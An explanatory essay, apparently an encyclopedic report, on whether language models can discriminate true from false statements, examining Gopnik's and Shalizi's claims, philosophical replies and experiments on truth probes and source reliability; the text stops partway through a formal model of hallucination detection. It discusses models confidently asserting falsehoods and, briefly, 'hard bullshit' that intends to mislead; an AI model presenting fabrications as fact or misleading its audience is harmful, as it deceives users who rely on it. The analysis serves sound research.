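# Can language models tell true from false representations of the world? The "Gopnikism" debate over hallucination

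## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. A model might give the wrong birthplace for a scientist, or describe a court case that never took place, in the same tone it uses to state the boiling point of water. Engineers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact.

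In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), three psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, call the well-known problem of hallucination "badly posed". They think the word is a mistake because it "implies that the agent discriminates between veridical and nonveridical representations", and "LLMs do not". A representation, whether in a mind, a machine or a text, is veridical if it matches how the world is and nonveridical if it does not. Someone who hallucinates a visitor in the kitchen can normally see who is there, and the hallucination is a lapse in that ability. This report uses "the no-discrimination claim" for the Berkeley view that a language model has no such ability.

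The statistician Cosma Shalizi, of Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different claim about the same errors, referred to here as the same-process claim. In his online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, Shalizi (2023) writes that an LLM "isn't doing anything differently when it 'hallucinates'" from when it gets things right. He credits the claim to "many people" and warns readers not to treat his working notes as authoritative.

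The two claims sound similar, but neither entails the other. A thermometer on a window ledge, for example, gives the air temperature in the shade but reads several degrees too high in direct sun. The liquid expands by the same physics in both cases, so the same-process claim is exactly true of the thermometer, yet its readings still carry a good deal of information about the weather. If someone hangs another thermometer on the shaded side of the house, a gap between the two readings is a sign that one of them is wrong, although both thermometers work as they always do. So a system can use the same process throughout and still contain the means to tell its good readings from its bad ones.

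The no-discrimination claim doesn't imply the same-process claim either. A woman may recall a childhood holiday because she remembers it, or because she has seen the photographs so often that she has built a memory out of them. These are different processes, and the first is much more likely to get the details right. But the two recollections may feel the same to her, and she may report both with equal conviction. If so, the same-process claim is false, but the no-discrimination claim is true, at least as far as her own judgment goes.

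### How the claims came together

The outlook behind both claims goes back to Alison Gopnik's July 2022 essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, "What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do". In the passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes on his blog, she refuses to say whether models such as GPT-3 are smart, because "intelligence and agency are the wrong categories" for them. She argues that they are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries. She compares asking whether GPT-3 knows about the world to asking whether her university's library is intelligent.

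In *Imitation versus Innovation*, a preprint of May 2023, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik developed the idea into a research program. The preprint already contrasts passing representations on with finding out whether they are true. They added the sentence about hallucination in the journal version that October, in a new passage on what training rewards and how models handle uncertainty.

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) thinks he coined the name "Gopnikism" for this outlook in late 2022 or early 2023. He says he may have picked it up from someone else, most plausibly the political scientist Henry Farrell, who is pretty sure he got it from Shalizi. The notebook section containing the same-process claim has an update dated June 2023, so the claim is probably older than the Berkeley sentence about veridical representations.

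In an essay circulating by January 2024, Farrell linked the two claims, treating Shalizi's as the blunter version of the Berkeley group's. He also described Yiu and her colleagues as calling models "incapable" of discriminating between true and false representations, when they had written that models "do not" do so.

Changing "do not" to "incapable" makes the claim stronger. "Do not" describes the models of 2023. It could have been true when the Berkeley group wrote it and false of a model released two years later, and the title of their paper ends with "(Yet)". "Incapable" is a claim about what such systems could do at all, so it needs an argument from their design or training.

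The wording changed again in March 2025, when Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and James Evans published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* in *Science*. They call hallucinations endemic because the models "have no conception of truth and falsity" and "simply sample and generate text and images". They deny that making models larger will turn them into intelligent agents, but they see no reason in principle why a future artificial system could not discover truths for itself. Lacking a conception of truth is also different from being unable to tell true from false, since a smoke alarm can detect smoke without having a conception of it.

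The later *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, is more guarded. In it, Farrell and Shalizi describe LLMs as statistical models that trade performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. They write that on rare or new cases such models "may not even give any signal" that the case is unfamiliar, which is a much weaker claim than "incapable", and they mention research on uncertainty that aims to detect such cases. The essay is mostly about bureaucracy, though, and Farrell and Shalizi do not present the remark as a change of mind.

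### What a cultural technology is

Every technology is cultural in the loose sense that people pass it down. Shalizi reserves the term "cultural technology" for one that changes how passing things down works, as writing, printing and sound recording did. His favorite comparison is the library catalog. In his account, prompting a model is something like searching a library for passages close to the prompt and then sampling from what follows them. He says "something like" because the model generates new text and is far too small to store all its training data. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026), the slides of a March 2026 talk, sums up the view by describing generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis that mechanizes tradition.

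The joint *Science* paper extends the comparison to social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies. A price compresses information about who makes what and who wants it into one usable number, losing most of the detail. Farrell and colleagues think of a model as a similarly lossy summary of human writing.

The no-discrimination claim needs support beyond the comparison with libraries. A library catalog separates fiction from non-fiction because librarians have sorted the books, and nobody takes this as evidence that the catalog is a mind. A model could likewise be entirely a cultural technology and still contain a usable record of which statements are true. Not everyone who sees LLMs as cultural technologies regards their distance from the world as a defect, either. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Farrell, 2025) counts Gopnikism as one of four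 such perspectives. Another is structuralism, which treats language as a system whose most important properties do not depend on the world it describes.

### How a model answers, and how researchers examine it

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often a word or part of one. Its basic operation is next-token prediction, which means computing a probability for every token that could follow the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ. This probability is written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ).

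Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, called the corpus. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a penalty. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if a document reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the model gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The same rule would have favored "Sydney" if the document had said "Sydney", and Gopnik's case for the no-discrimination claim starts from this fact.

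To produce text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation. Shalizi writes the probability of drawing token s as Pr(s) ∝ exp(βzₛ), where zₛ is the score the network computes for s and β is a number the operator sets. A very high β makes the program almost always draw the top-scoring token, while a β of zero makes every token equally likely, whatever came before. At values in between, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Shalizi describes every answer, true or false, as a sample from the distribution of text that follows the prompt, and the same-process claim is based on this description.

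Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how the model answers. Much of it has relied on people who rate the model's outputs, and Farrell and colleagues put the number of raters in the tens of thousands. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that training on human ratings aims, to some extent, at a different distribution of text from the corpus. An argument about what pretraining rewards therefore covers only part of a chatbot's training.

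A language model converts incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares these layers to the floors of a tall building, each passing its results up to the next. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token position. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true.

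Researchers often score a probe, or any other detector of errors, by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector of false statements gives two false statements scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two true ones scores of 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four false-true pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

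Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent of them are correct. The confidence can be a figure that the model states in words or one that researchers compute from its token probabilities. A system can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and gives every answer 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because it does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A detector can also rank every case correctly while its scores are far too high or too low.

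We also need to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, which no amount of data will remove. A model asked how a fair coin will land should give heads and tails equal probability. If it gives equal probability to March and April as the birth month of an obscure nineteenth-century clergyman, it lacks the fact, but the probabilities may look identical in the two cases. Yiu and colleagues say, just before their sentence on hallucination, that output probabilities do not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, although developers have trained models to estimate how likely their claims are to be valid.

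When a model declines to answer, or answers that it does not know, researchers speak of abstention.

### Four things "discriminate" could mean

Most of the argument about the no-discrimination claim depends on what its verb means, which the Berkeley authors do not define. The verb has at least four possible meanings, and each requires different evidence.

The least demanding is correlation, which means that some quantity inside the model, in its hidden states or output probabilities, differs on average between true and false statements. A probe with an AUROC clearly above 0.5 on statements not used to train it would establish this.

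Tracking also requires the signal to follow truth itself, not something that usually accompanies it. The most obvious example is familiarity. If people write true sentences more often than false ones, a measure of how commonplace a sentence sounds will correlate with truth. But it will give a high score to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and a low score to a true sentence about a village nobody writes about. To test for tracking, researchers therefore have to include familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths. Shalizi raises a similar worry about whether models learn the structure of whatever they model. He notes that many tests in the literature show at best that a model has learned something correlated with the right structure on the kind of data it trained on. He prefers the approach of Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who gave a model an artificial world whose true structure they knew.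 They then checked whether it treated sequences leading to the same state as equivalent, and sequences leading to different states as different.

Another question is whether the model uses the signal that separates true from false representations. A neuroscientist with a scanner might one day be able to tell the woman's real memory of her holiday from the one she built out of photographs, but this would not help her unless the difference also affected what she said. Similarly, researchers may be able to read more out of a network with a probe than the network uses when it answers. Evidence of use would be that the model abstains or hedges when the signal is weak. Stronger evidence would be that its answers change when researchers alter only the signal.

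The most demanding reading requires correction, meaning that the model can check a representation against the world and revise it. This reading is closest to Gopnik's own concerns. In her account, human perception and scientific theories address what psychologists call the inverse problem, which is working out the structure of the world from the data it gives us. Yiu and colleagues allow that some AI systems do something similar, especially robots and other programs that act on their surroundings and learn from the results. They do not think that statistical inference over existing text amounts to solving the inverse problem.

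These readings can't be ranked so that each one implies all the weaker ones. Tracking implies correlation, but a model could make good use of a signal that only correlates with truth. For example, it could abstain on unfamiliar topics only because they are unfamiliar. A program that runs the code it has written, reads the error message and tries again is correcting itself against something outside it, even if nothing in its hidden states marked the code as faulty beforehand.

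The passage supports more than one reading of the Berkeley group's claim. Their remarks on truth-seeking and the external world point to correction, while their remark about output probabilities concerns signals inside the model and so fits correlation or tracking. A single probe that reliably beats chance on new statements would refute them if they meant correlation, but no probe, however accurate, could refute them if they meant correction.

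## Gopnik's argument from what the training rewards

Yiu and colleagues did not reach the no-discrimination claim by giving models true and false statements to sort. They inferred it from what developers train language models to do. The inference needs five steps, and the authors leave the fourth unstated:

1. Perception, causal inference and theory formation check representations against the world, which is how they address the inverse problem.
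2. Cultural transmission copies representations from one person to another, whatever their relation to the world.
3. Next-token prediction rewards a model only for transmission, since the penalty depends only on what somebody wrote.
4. A system acquires only the capacities that its designers trained it to have.
5. So nothing in a language model serves to separate true representations from false ones.

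The inverse problem is hard because many different worlds would produce the same data. A small dog nearby and a large dog far away cast the same image on the retina, and a person may have to walk closer to find out which it is. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell quotes the Berkeley group's description of the target as "a novel, changing, external world". Because that world changes, even a very large store of old answers goes out of date.

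Transmission has a different standard of success. A monk who copies a medical manuscript succeeds if the copy matches the original, even if the remedy in it is useless. Correcting the remedy would make the copy less faithful.

Yiu and colleagues draw on research with children to show that copying and truth-seeking can conflict. Children overimitate, meaning that after watching an adult open a puzzle box, they tend to copy every action, including ones that plainly do nothing, such as tapping the lid with a stick. This is a poor way to find out how the box works, but a good way to learn a craft, because a beginner can't tell which steps of an old recipe remove the poison from a root and which are only habit.

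Children also believe much of what people tell them, including things they cannot check, such as that germs cause disease. A child with a mistaken teacher can learn the mistake as readily as a fact. But by about age four, children prefer to learn from people who have been right before. This complicates the argument, because a learner can to some extent filter testimony for truth without observing the thing itself.

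The representations that people pass on are also not a random selection. Farrell describes culture as knowledge that people gained largely by exploring the world. He supposes that what survives is on average somewhat helpful, although errors can persist. Even if no step of the copying checks for truth, the copied material can still tend to be true. How strongly this holds for the text that models learn from is an empirical question.

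### From "not designed to" to "does not"

The unstated step is false as a general rule, and perception is a counterexample. Natural selection favors traits that help organisms leave offspring, and it favors accurate perception only where accuracy does that. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that prey animals may often register a predator that is not there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed attack. Even so, a gazelle can tell a lion from a bush. If a capacity to track truth could come only from a process that aimed at truth, perception would lack it, and Gopnik's contrast between perception and transmission would fail.

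Prediction can have side effects of the same kind. One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody built the rules or the board into it, but there is good evidence that it developed an internal representation of the state of the board. The training penalty was based only on the network's predictions, but keeping track of the board was an efficient way to predict the next move. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that such representations causally affect the output of these systems. Othello is an easy case, however, because the recorded games obey the rules, whereas people who write about the world lie and make mistakes.

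Truth still matters for prediction when some writers are mistaken, as an invented example shows. Suppose a corpus names a village's county 100 times. Fifty mentions come from reference works and are all correct. The other fifty come from forum posts, where 30 are correct and 20 name the same wrong county. A model that ignores the source does best by giving the correct county a probability of 0.8 everywhere, for an average penalty of about 0.50. A model that distinguishes the sources can give it a probability of 1 in reference works and 0.6 in forum posts, which reduces the average penalty to about 0.34.

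So next-token prediction can reward a model for tracking which kind of writer tends to be right, but it doesn't reward truth as such. If the model gave the correct county a probability of 1 in the forum posts too, its penalty on the 20 wrong posts would be infinite.

Yiu and colleagues could answer that truth affects animals and language models differently. A gazelle that overlooks a lion is in danger whatever other gazelles believe, whereas a model that repeats a universal error is not penalized in training. This is correct, and it is a reason to expect models to repeat popular misconceptions and to make mistakes about things that have changed since the developers collected the corpus. It is a much weaker reason to expect errors where most writers got things right.

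They could also say that a by-product does not count. The sound of a heartbeat helps a doctor make a diagnosis, but the heart's function is not to make that sound. Similarly, a model might process true and false statements differently without that difference having a function. But the no-discrimination claim would then be very weak, because it would be compatible with hidden states that separate true statements from false ones perfectly. And if training preserved the difference because it lowered the penalty, the difference probably does have a function.

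Gopnik and her coauthors can fairly reply that even if training could produce the ability to tell true from false as a by-product, it may not have done so. But without a general rule that training can't produce this ability, their claim that models lack it is a hypothesis about particular models, which has to be checked by examining their internals or testing their behavior.

Their most defensible reply is that a model can't use text alone to correct an error that every text shares. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* quotes Gopnik as saying that AI systems would need "some kind of embodied active, curious intervention and experimentation on the real world". But this reply explains little about ordinary hallucinations. When a model gets a famous scientist's birthplace wrong, the right answer is usually in several encyclopedias, and the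 model did not need an experiment to find it.

### Meaning and reference

The computational linguists Bender and Koller made a similar argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), three years before the Berkeley paper. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression e with the communicative intents i that it can evoke. These intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Another relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings s, which stay the same across contexts. A standing meaning must provide some way to test an expression for truth against a model of the world. A system trained only on text is given members of E and nothing from I or S, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has "a priori no way to learn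 meaning".

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one castaway's replies, then cuts the cable and takes his place. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only send back something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

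Because later models often give plausible answers to questions like these, Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the substitution. But by Bender and Koller's standards, better answers don't settle whether a model understands. They discuss what would follow if translation systems trained only on separate texts in each language became as accurate as systems trained on matched translations. One possible conclusion, they write, is that accurate translation does not require understanding. If so, a model without meaning, in their sense, might also sort true sentences from false ones very accurately, so their argument supports Gopnik less than it seems to.

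Bender and Koller also restrict their thesis to systems that learn from form alone. They accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of the programming language Java from unit tests, which are pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. Public collections of Java code contain many such tests, but the system would need to recognize them as tests, and Bender and Koller think its developers would have to equip it to do so.

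Coelho Mollo and Millière answer the octopus argument by appealing to testimony. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their words still refer to it because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to people who have. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as a further link in this chain. Their question is about referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it represents. Connecting a word to other words, an image or a database entry only connects representations with one another. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

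On their account, an internal state is referentially grounded if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved it because it carries that information. The second condition allows for error. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken, whereas a neuron whose function is to detect edges is mistaken when it fires and there is no edge.

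In next-token prediction, a model succeeds when its prediction matches the next token in the text, which is a standard inside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a standard outside language in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. People rank a model's answers according to norms that typically include truthfulness, another model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the resulting chatbot has acquired the function of producing true statements. If they are right, the training no longer rewards only transmission.

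But human feedback is an imperfect link to the world. Raters can't check everything, so the training favors answers that look true to a person with limited time. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald also object that models without this training seem to write meaningful text, so human feedback can't be what makes the text meaningful.

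Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, if correct, would establish that a chatbot's false statements are genuine misrepresentations, and not strings that only readers interpret as false. It would not refute the no-discrimination claim. They state that a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it has the function of telling the truth, so a chatbot could have this function and perform it very badly, like a smoke alarm with a faulty sensor.

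Lederman and Mahowald start from Gopnik's view, which they rename "bibliotechnism", and ask how a technology without beliefs could write a new, meaningful sentence. They answer that meaning can be derivative. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if the page blew into a faulty copier. They also imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false but still meaningful, because its words come from human writers and its structure comes from the original sentence.

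In their account, a language model inherits intelligibility from its data. Their rough test for this kind of inheritance is whether a model would reliably produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible data, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. They think it would do both.

The same test gives a more mixed result for truth. A model trained only on falsehoods would probably repeat many of them, but a model trained only on truths would still produce false sentences, much as the name-swapping program turns a true sentence into a false one. So training preserves truth less reliably than it preserves intelligibility. This version of Gopnik's worry is more precise, and it allows that training preserves some truth.

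Lederman and Mahowald do not think bibliotechnism is a complete account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably no earlier text had used it for him, so the model could not have copied the reference. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre.

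Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald therefore argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should take such cases as evidence that language models have beliefs. A defender of Gopnik could answer that the name refers to Robespierre because readers recognize him in the description. Lederman and Mahowald call this the most promising reply, but they worry that if the wind blew the same words into the sand, the words would be just as readable but would mean nothing. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet established how reliably models can do such tasks.

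The literary theorist Leif Weatherby, who defends structuralism, would drop the demand for reference to the world. *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (Farrell, 2025) reports the argument of his book *Language Machines*. Weatherby holds that most theories of meaning assume a "ladder of reference" that rests on contact with the world. He thinks language models are a reason to abandon the ladder, since they produce recognizable language without that contact. In an interview with Manley, he criticizes what he calls remainder humanism, the habit of conceding that machines can do something while insisting that "we can do it better or more truly". He could easily see an example in Gopnik's argument, in which children seek truth and machines transmit information.

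Weatherby still needs and uses a distinction between right and wrong answers. He describes a model that was relatively accurate about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work of critical theory. When he asked it about a colleague's book on critical theory and mathematics, its answers kept returning to the idea that mathematics is socially constructed, which is not the colleague's view. Weatherby's explanation, which Farrell calls somewhat speculative, is that the model has dense patterns to draw on for the famous book because people have written so much about it, but draws on patterns from neighboring debates for the obscure one. He can judge these answers without appealing to anything outside language because they concern what a book argues, but he could not judge an answer about the safe dose of a drug that way.

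### Indifference to truth and the means to represent it

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) also want to replace the word "hallucination". In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, they use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who does not care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who tries to hide it. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in a Language Log post also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit "need not be false", because what it misrepresents is what the speaker is up to. The label therefore applies to a chatbot's correct answers as much as to its errors, which puts it closer to the same-process claim than to the no-discrimination claim.

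Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They think chatbots clearly produce the soft kind. They are less sure about the hard kind, and they repeat in the published correction to their paper that they are "not confident" that chatbots have intentions.

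A lack of concern for truth is only weak evidence of an inability to recognize it. A politician who bullshits about unemployment may know the exact rate. Post-training also weakens the claim that models are indifferent to truth, at least if we judge indifference by how the system is designed. Developers who reward accurate answers have built some regard for truth into the training process, even if they measure accuracy imperfectly.

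Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, thinks a language model is worse off than a bullshitter. A bullshitter understands the norm of telling the truth and could follow it but ignores it, whereas a model, in Mácha's view, has no concept of truth to ignore. Like the Berkeley group, Mácha dislikes the word "hallucination". Mácha's reason is that the word suggests the model knows the truth but misperceives it.

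Mácha separates two problems. The truth source problem is that neither the training data nor users' prompts reliably mark which statements are true. The truth representation problem is that a model has no internal representation of propositions, the true or false claims that sentences express. Either problem could exist without the other. A model trained only on true sentences might still have no way to represent them as true, while a model that could represent truths well might have no reliable source of them.

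Mácha blames the representation problem for what he calls confabulation, in which a model confidently asserts something that appears nowhere in its training data. He says hallucinations are typically confabulations, but acknowledges the possible objection that this is hard to back up empirically.

His distinction also helps to locate the gap in the Berkeley argument. Its premises, that the corpus does not label true statements and that the penalty does not depend on truth, are about the source. Its conclusion, that nothing in the model separates true from false, is about representation, so reaching it requires a further argument. Mácha argues that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, whereas truth belongs to whole sentences or propositions.

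This fairly describes the numbers a model first assigns to each token, before it takes the rest of the sentence into account. But the hidden states in later layers also depend on earlier tokens. By the period at the end of "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a hidden state can carry information about the whole sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed looking for propositions in the middle layers. Mácha objects that Chalmers plays down how common hallucination is and that changes in post-training make the approach unstable. Mácha would prefer to build simple propositions into the model's basic vectors. But frequent errors are weak evidence that a model can't represent propositions, since a person who is often wrong about capital cities still has beliefs about them.

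## Whether text carries enough information to separate truth from falsehood

A model that can distinguish reference works from forum posts predicts both better, but many passages carry no obvious sign of who wrote them. The model can then rely only on the content, which can still help because writers who get one thing right tend to get other things right too.

Suppose 80 percent of the writers in a corpus are always right. The other 20 percent answer every question by picking at random from ten options, one of which is correct. Each writer makes two statements on unrelated subjects, such as the capital of a country and the birthplace of a scientist, and the model has to predict the answer in the second.

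Over the whole corpus, 82 percent of the statements are true, including the tenth of guesses that are correct. A predictor that ignores the first statement does best by giving the correct second answer a probability of 0.82 and each of the nine wrong answers 0.02. Its average penalty is about 0.87.

A predictor that judges whether the first statement is true does better. If it is true, the writer is reliable with probability 0.80/0.82, or about 0.976, and the second statement is true with probability 0.976 + 0.024 × 0.1, or about 0.98. If the first statement is false, the writer must be a guesser, and the probability that the second is true drops to 0.1. Using these probabilities reduces the average penalty to about 0.54. Training that rewards only prediction can therefore reward a model for determining whether what it has just read is true.

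To judge the first statement, the predictor needs the right answer, which it can also get from the corpus. More than four fifths of the writers name the same capital, and the wrong answers are spread across nine other cities, so the predictor treats the most common answer as the true one.

This works only because the guessers' mistakes are random. If they all copied their answers from one faulty almanac, a predictor would still gain by distinguishing them from the reliable writers, but after one false statement it would do best to predict the almanac's next error. If the almanac's readers outnumbered the reliable writers, the most common answer would be false. The corpus would still divide into two groups, but these statistics wouldn't show which group was right. Slips of memory are often scattered like the guessers' answers, whereas propaganda and popular myths tend to repeat the same errors,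 as the almanac's readers would.

### How a small network learns to judge a statement

The example depends on the assumption that true statements are more likely to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For instance, if a text calls the moon landing a hoax, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to follow.

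To test whether this pattern is enough to make a network represent truth, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial corpus of four-token sequences, written x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise the program draws both at random, and no word or stylistic feature marks the false sequences.

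They also calculated how much a model gains by working out which kind of sequence it is reading. As the number of possible attributes grows, the saving on y′ approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

In the guessers example, ρ is 0.8 and the saving is about 0.33. If there were a very large number of possible answers, the saving would be about 0.50, because a guesser would almost never be right by luck. The saving is largest when half the sequences are true, and it falls to zero as ρ approaches 1.

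Networks trained on such sequences learned in two phases. In the main experiment, 99 percent of the sequences were true, and the network had a single attention layer, which combines information from different tokens. The network memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training. At that stage it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even when the first attribute was wrong. A linear classifier could separate true sequences from false ones by their hidden states only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute in false sequences, which lowered its penalty.

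The network separates true statements from false ones by comparing them with what it has memorized. In the simplest version, the attention layer adds contributions from the subject and the attribute. The subject contributes a vector for its correct attribute minus a vector for itself. The attribute contributes roughly the reverse, a vector for the subject it belongs to minus a vector for itself. These contributions largely cancel when the subject and attribute match, as with France and Paris, but leave a large remainder when they don't, as with France and Rome.

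A standard step called normalization then divides the whole vector by its length. This strengthens the network's prediction of the next attribute after a true statement, when the vector is short, but weakens it after a false one, when the remainder makes the vector longer. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this simple model a linear classifier can separate true from false at the first attribute only if the network includes normalization.

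In this simple model, the separation emerged even when every sequence in the corpus was true. When Ravfogel and colleagues let training adjust all of the network's parameters, however, the separation emerged only if the corpus contained some falsehoods. It still emerged when 99.9 percent of the sequences were true, but it took longer.

Small transformers with up to nine layers went through the same two phases when they learned from simple English sentences, paired so that true sentences followed true ones and false sentences followed false ones. The researchers also tested Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained mainly on natural text, by having it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's hidden states in the direction from false sentences to true ones tended to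 make the correct answer more likely again.

Llama-3-8B contains a signal that correlates with truth and affects its answers. But the false sentences were presumably also unexpected, and a model might become less confident after any unexpected text. The experiment does not distinguish an effect of falsehood from an effect of surprise.

There is less evidence that real text has the pattern the hypothesis requires. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for it in 2,913 news articles whose events annotators had labeled by whether they happened. In 0.09 percent of pairs of events from the same article, both events were labeled "certainly false", about twice the rate expected by chance. However, these labels concern what an article presents as having happened. If a newspaper correctly reports that the unions called off a strike, the strike counts as certainly false. The clustering of these labels is therefore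 weak evidence that false claims cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge other differences between their artificial corpus and natural text, including that real errors are not uniformly random. They think their mechanism is probably one of several that could lead a network to encode truth.

### Learning which sources to trust

People who catch a writer in several mistakes usually trust that writer's next article less. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model would do something similar across separate documents.

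They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The training data included definitions linking an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, representing two sources. In the first stage, the model also saw questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions from the reliable source always matched these answers, so if that source identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions from the unreliable source never matched, so if that source identified abc as Socrates, the answers described someone else.

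The second stage contained new definitions from both sources but no questions or answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the definition. The model was correct more often when the definition came from the reliable source. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the sources differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned.

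The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs with different random strings. It first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It depended on how well the string predicted reliability, and vanished when the string was uninformative. When the string was right 95 percent of the time, the model relied on it more than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. Relying on a source with a good record is often sensible, but it means accepting that source's occasional errors.

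One result does not fit the general pattern. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions that began with a third, unfamiliar string than on those from the reliable source. They could not explain this, and in a version that combined the two stages, the model did better on definitions from the reliable source.

They also trained probes to test whether the model, when answering a question about an alias, had information about which source had defined it. In the standard setup the probes failed, so the model probably did not recall how reliable the source had been and use that to judge the definition. The source's reliability had affected how much the model learned from each definition, but apparently left no record that the model could use later. Training could in this way make a model's answers more accurate without giving it a way to tell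 which ones are likely to be wrong.

"Reliable" in this experiment means only that a source's statements helped to predict other text. A source that agreed with a large body of consistent errors would also have counted as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

### What a detector can learn from correct text alone

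In nearly all of these experiments the models learned from corpora that contained falsehoods. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask what a hallucination detector could learn from a corpus without any. They describe the problem as a game with the following parts:

- X is a countable set of statements.
- L₁, L₂, … are candidate worlds, each consisting of the statements that would be true in it.
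- K is the actual world, which is one of the candidates.
- G is the set of statements that the language model produces. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

An adversary shows the detector statements from K one at a time, in any order and with repeats, as long as every true statement appears eventually. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to a candidate world or to G. After each step it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

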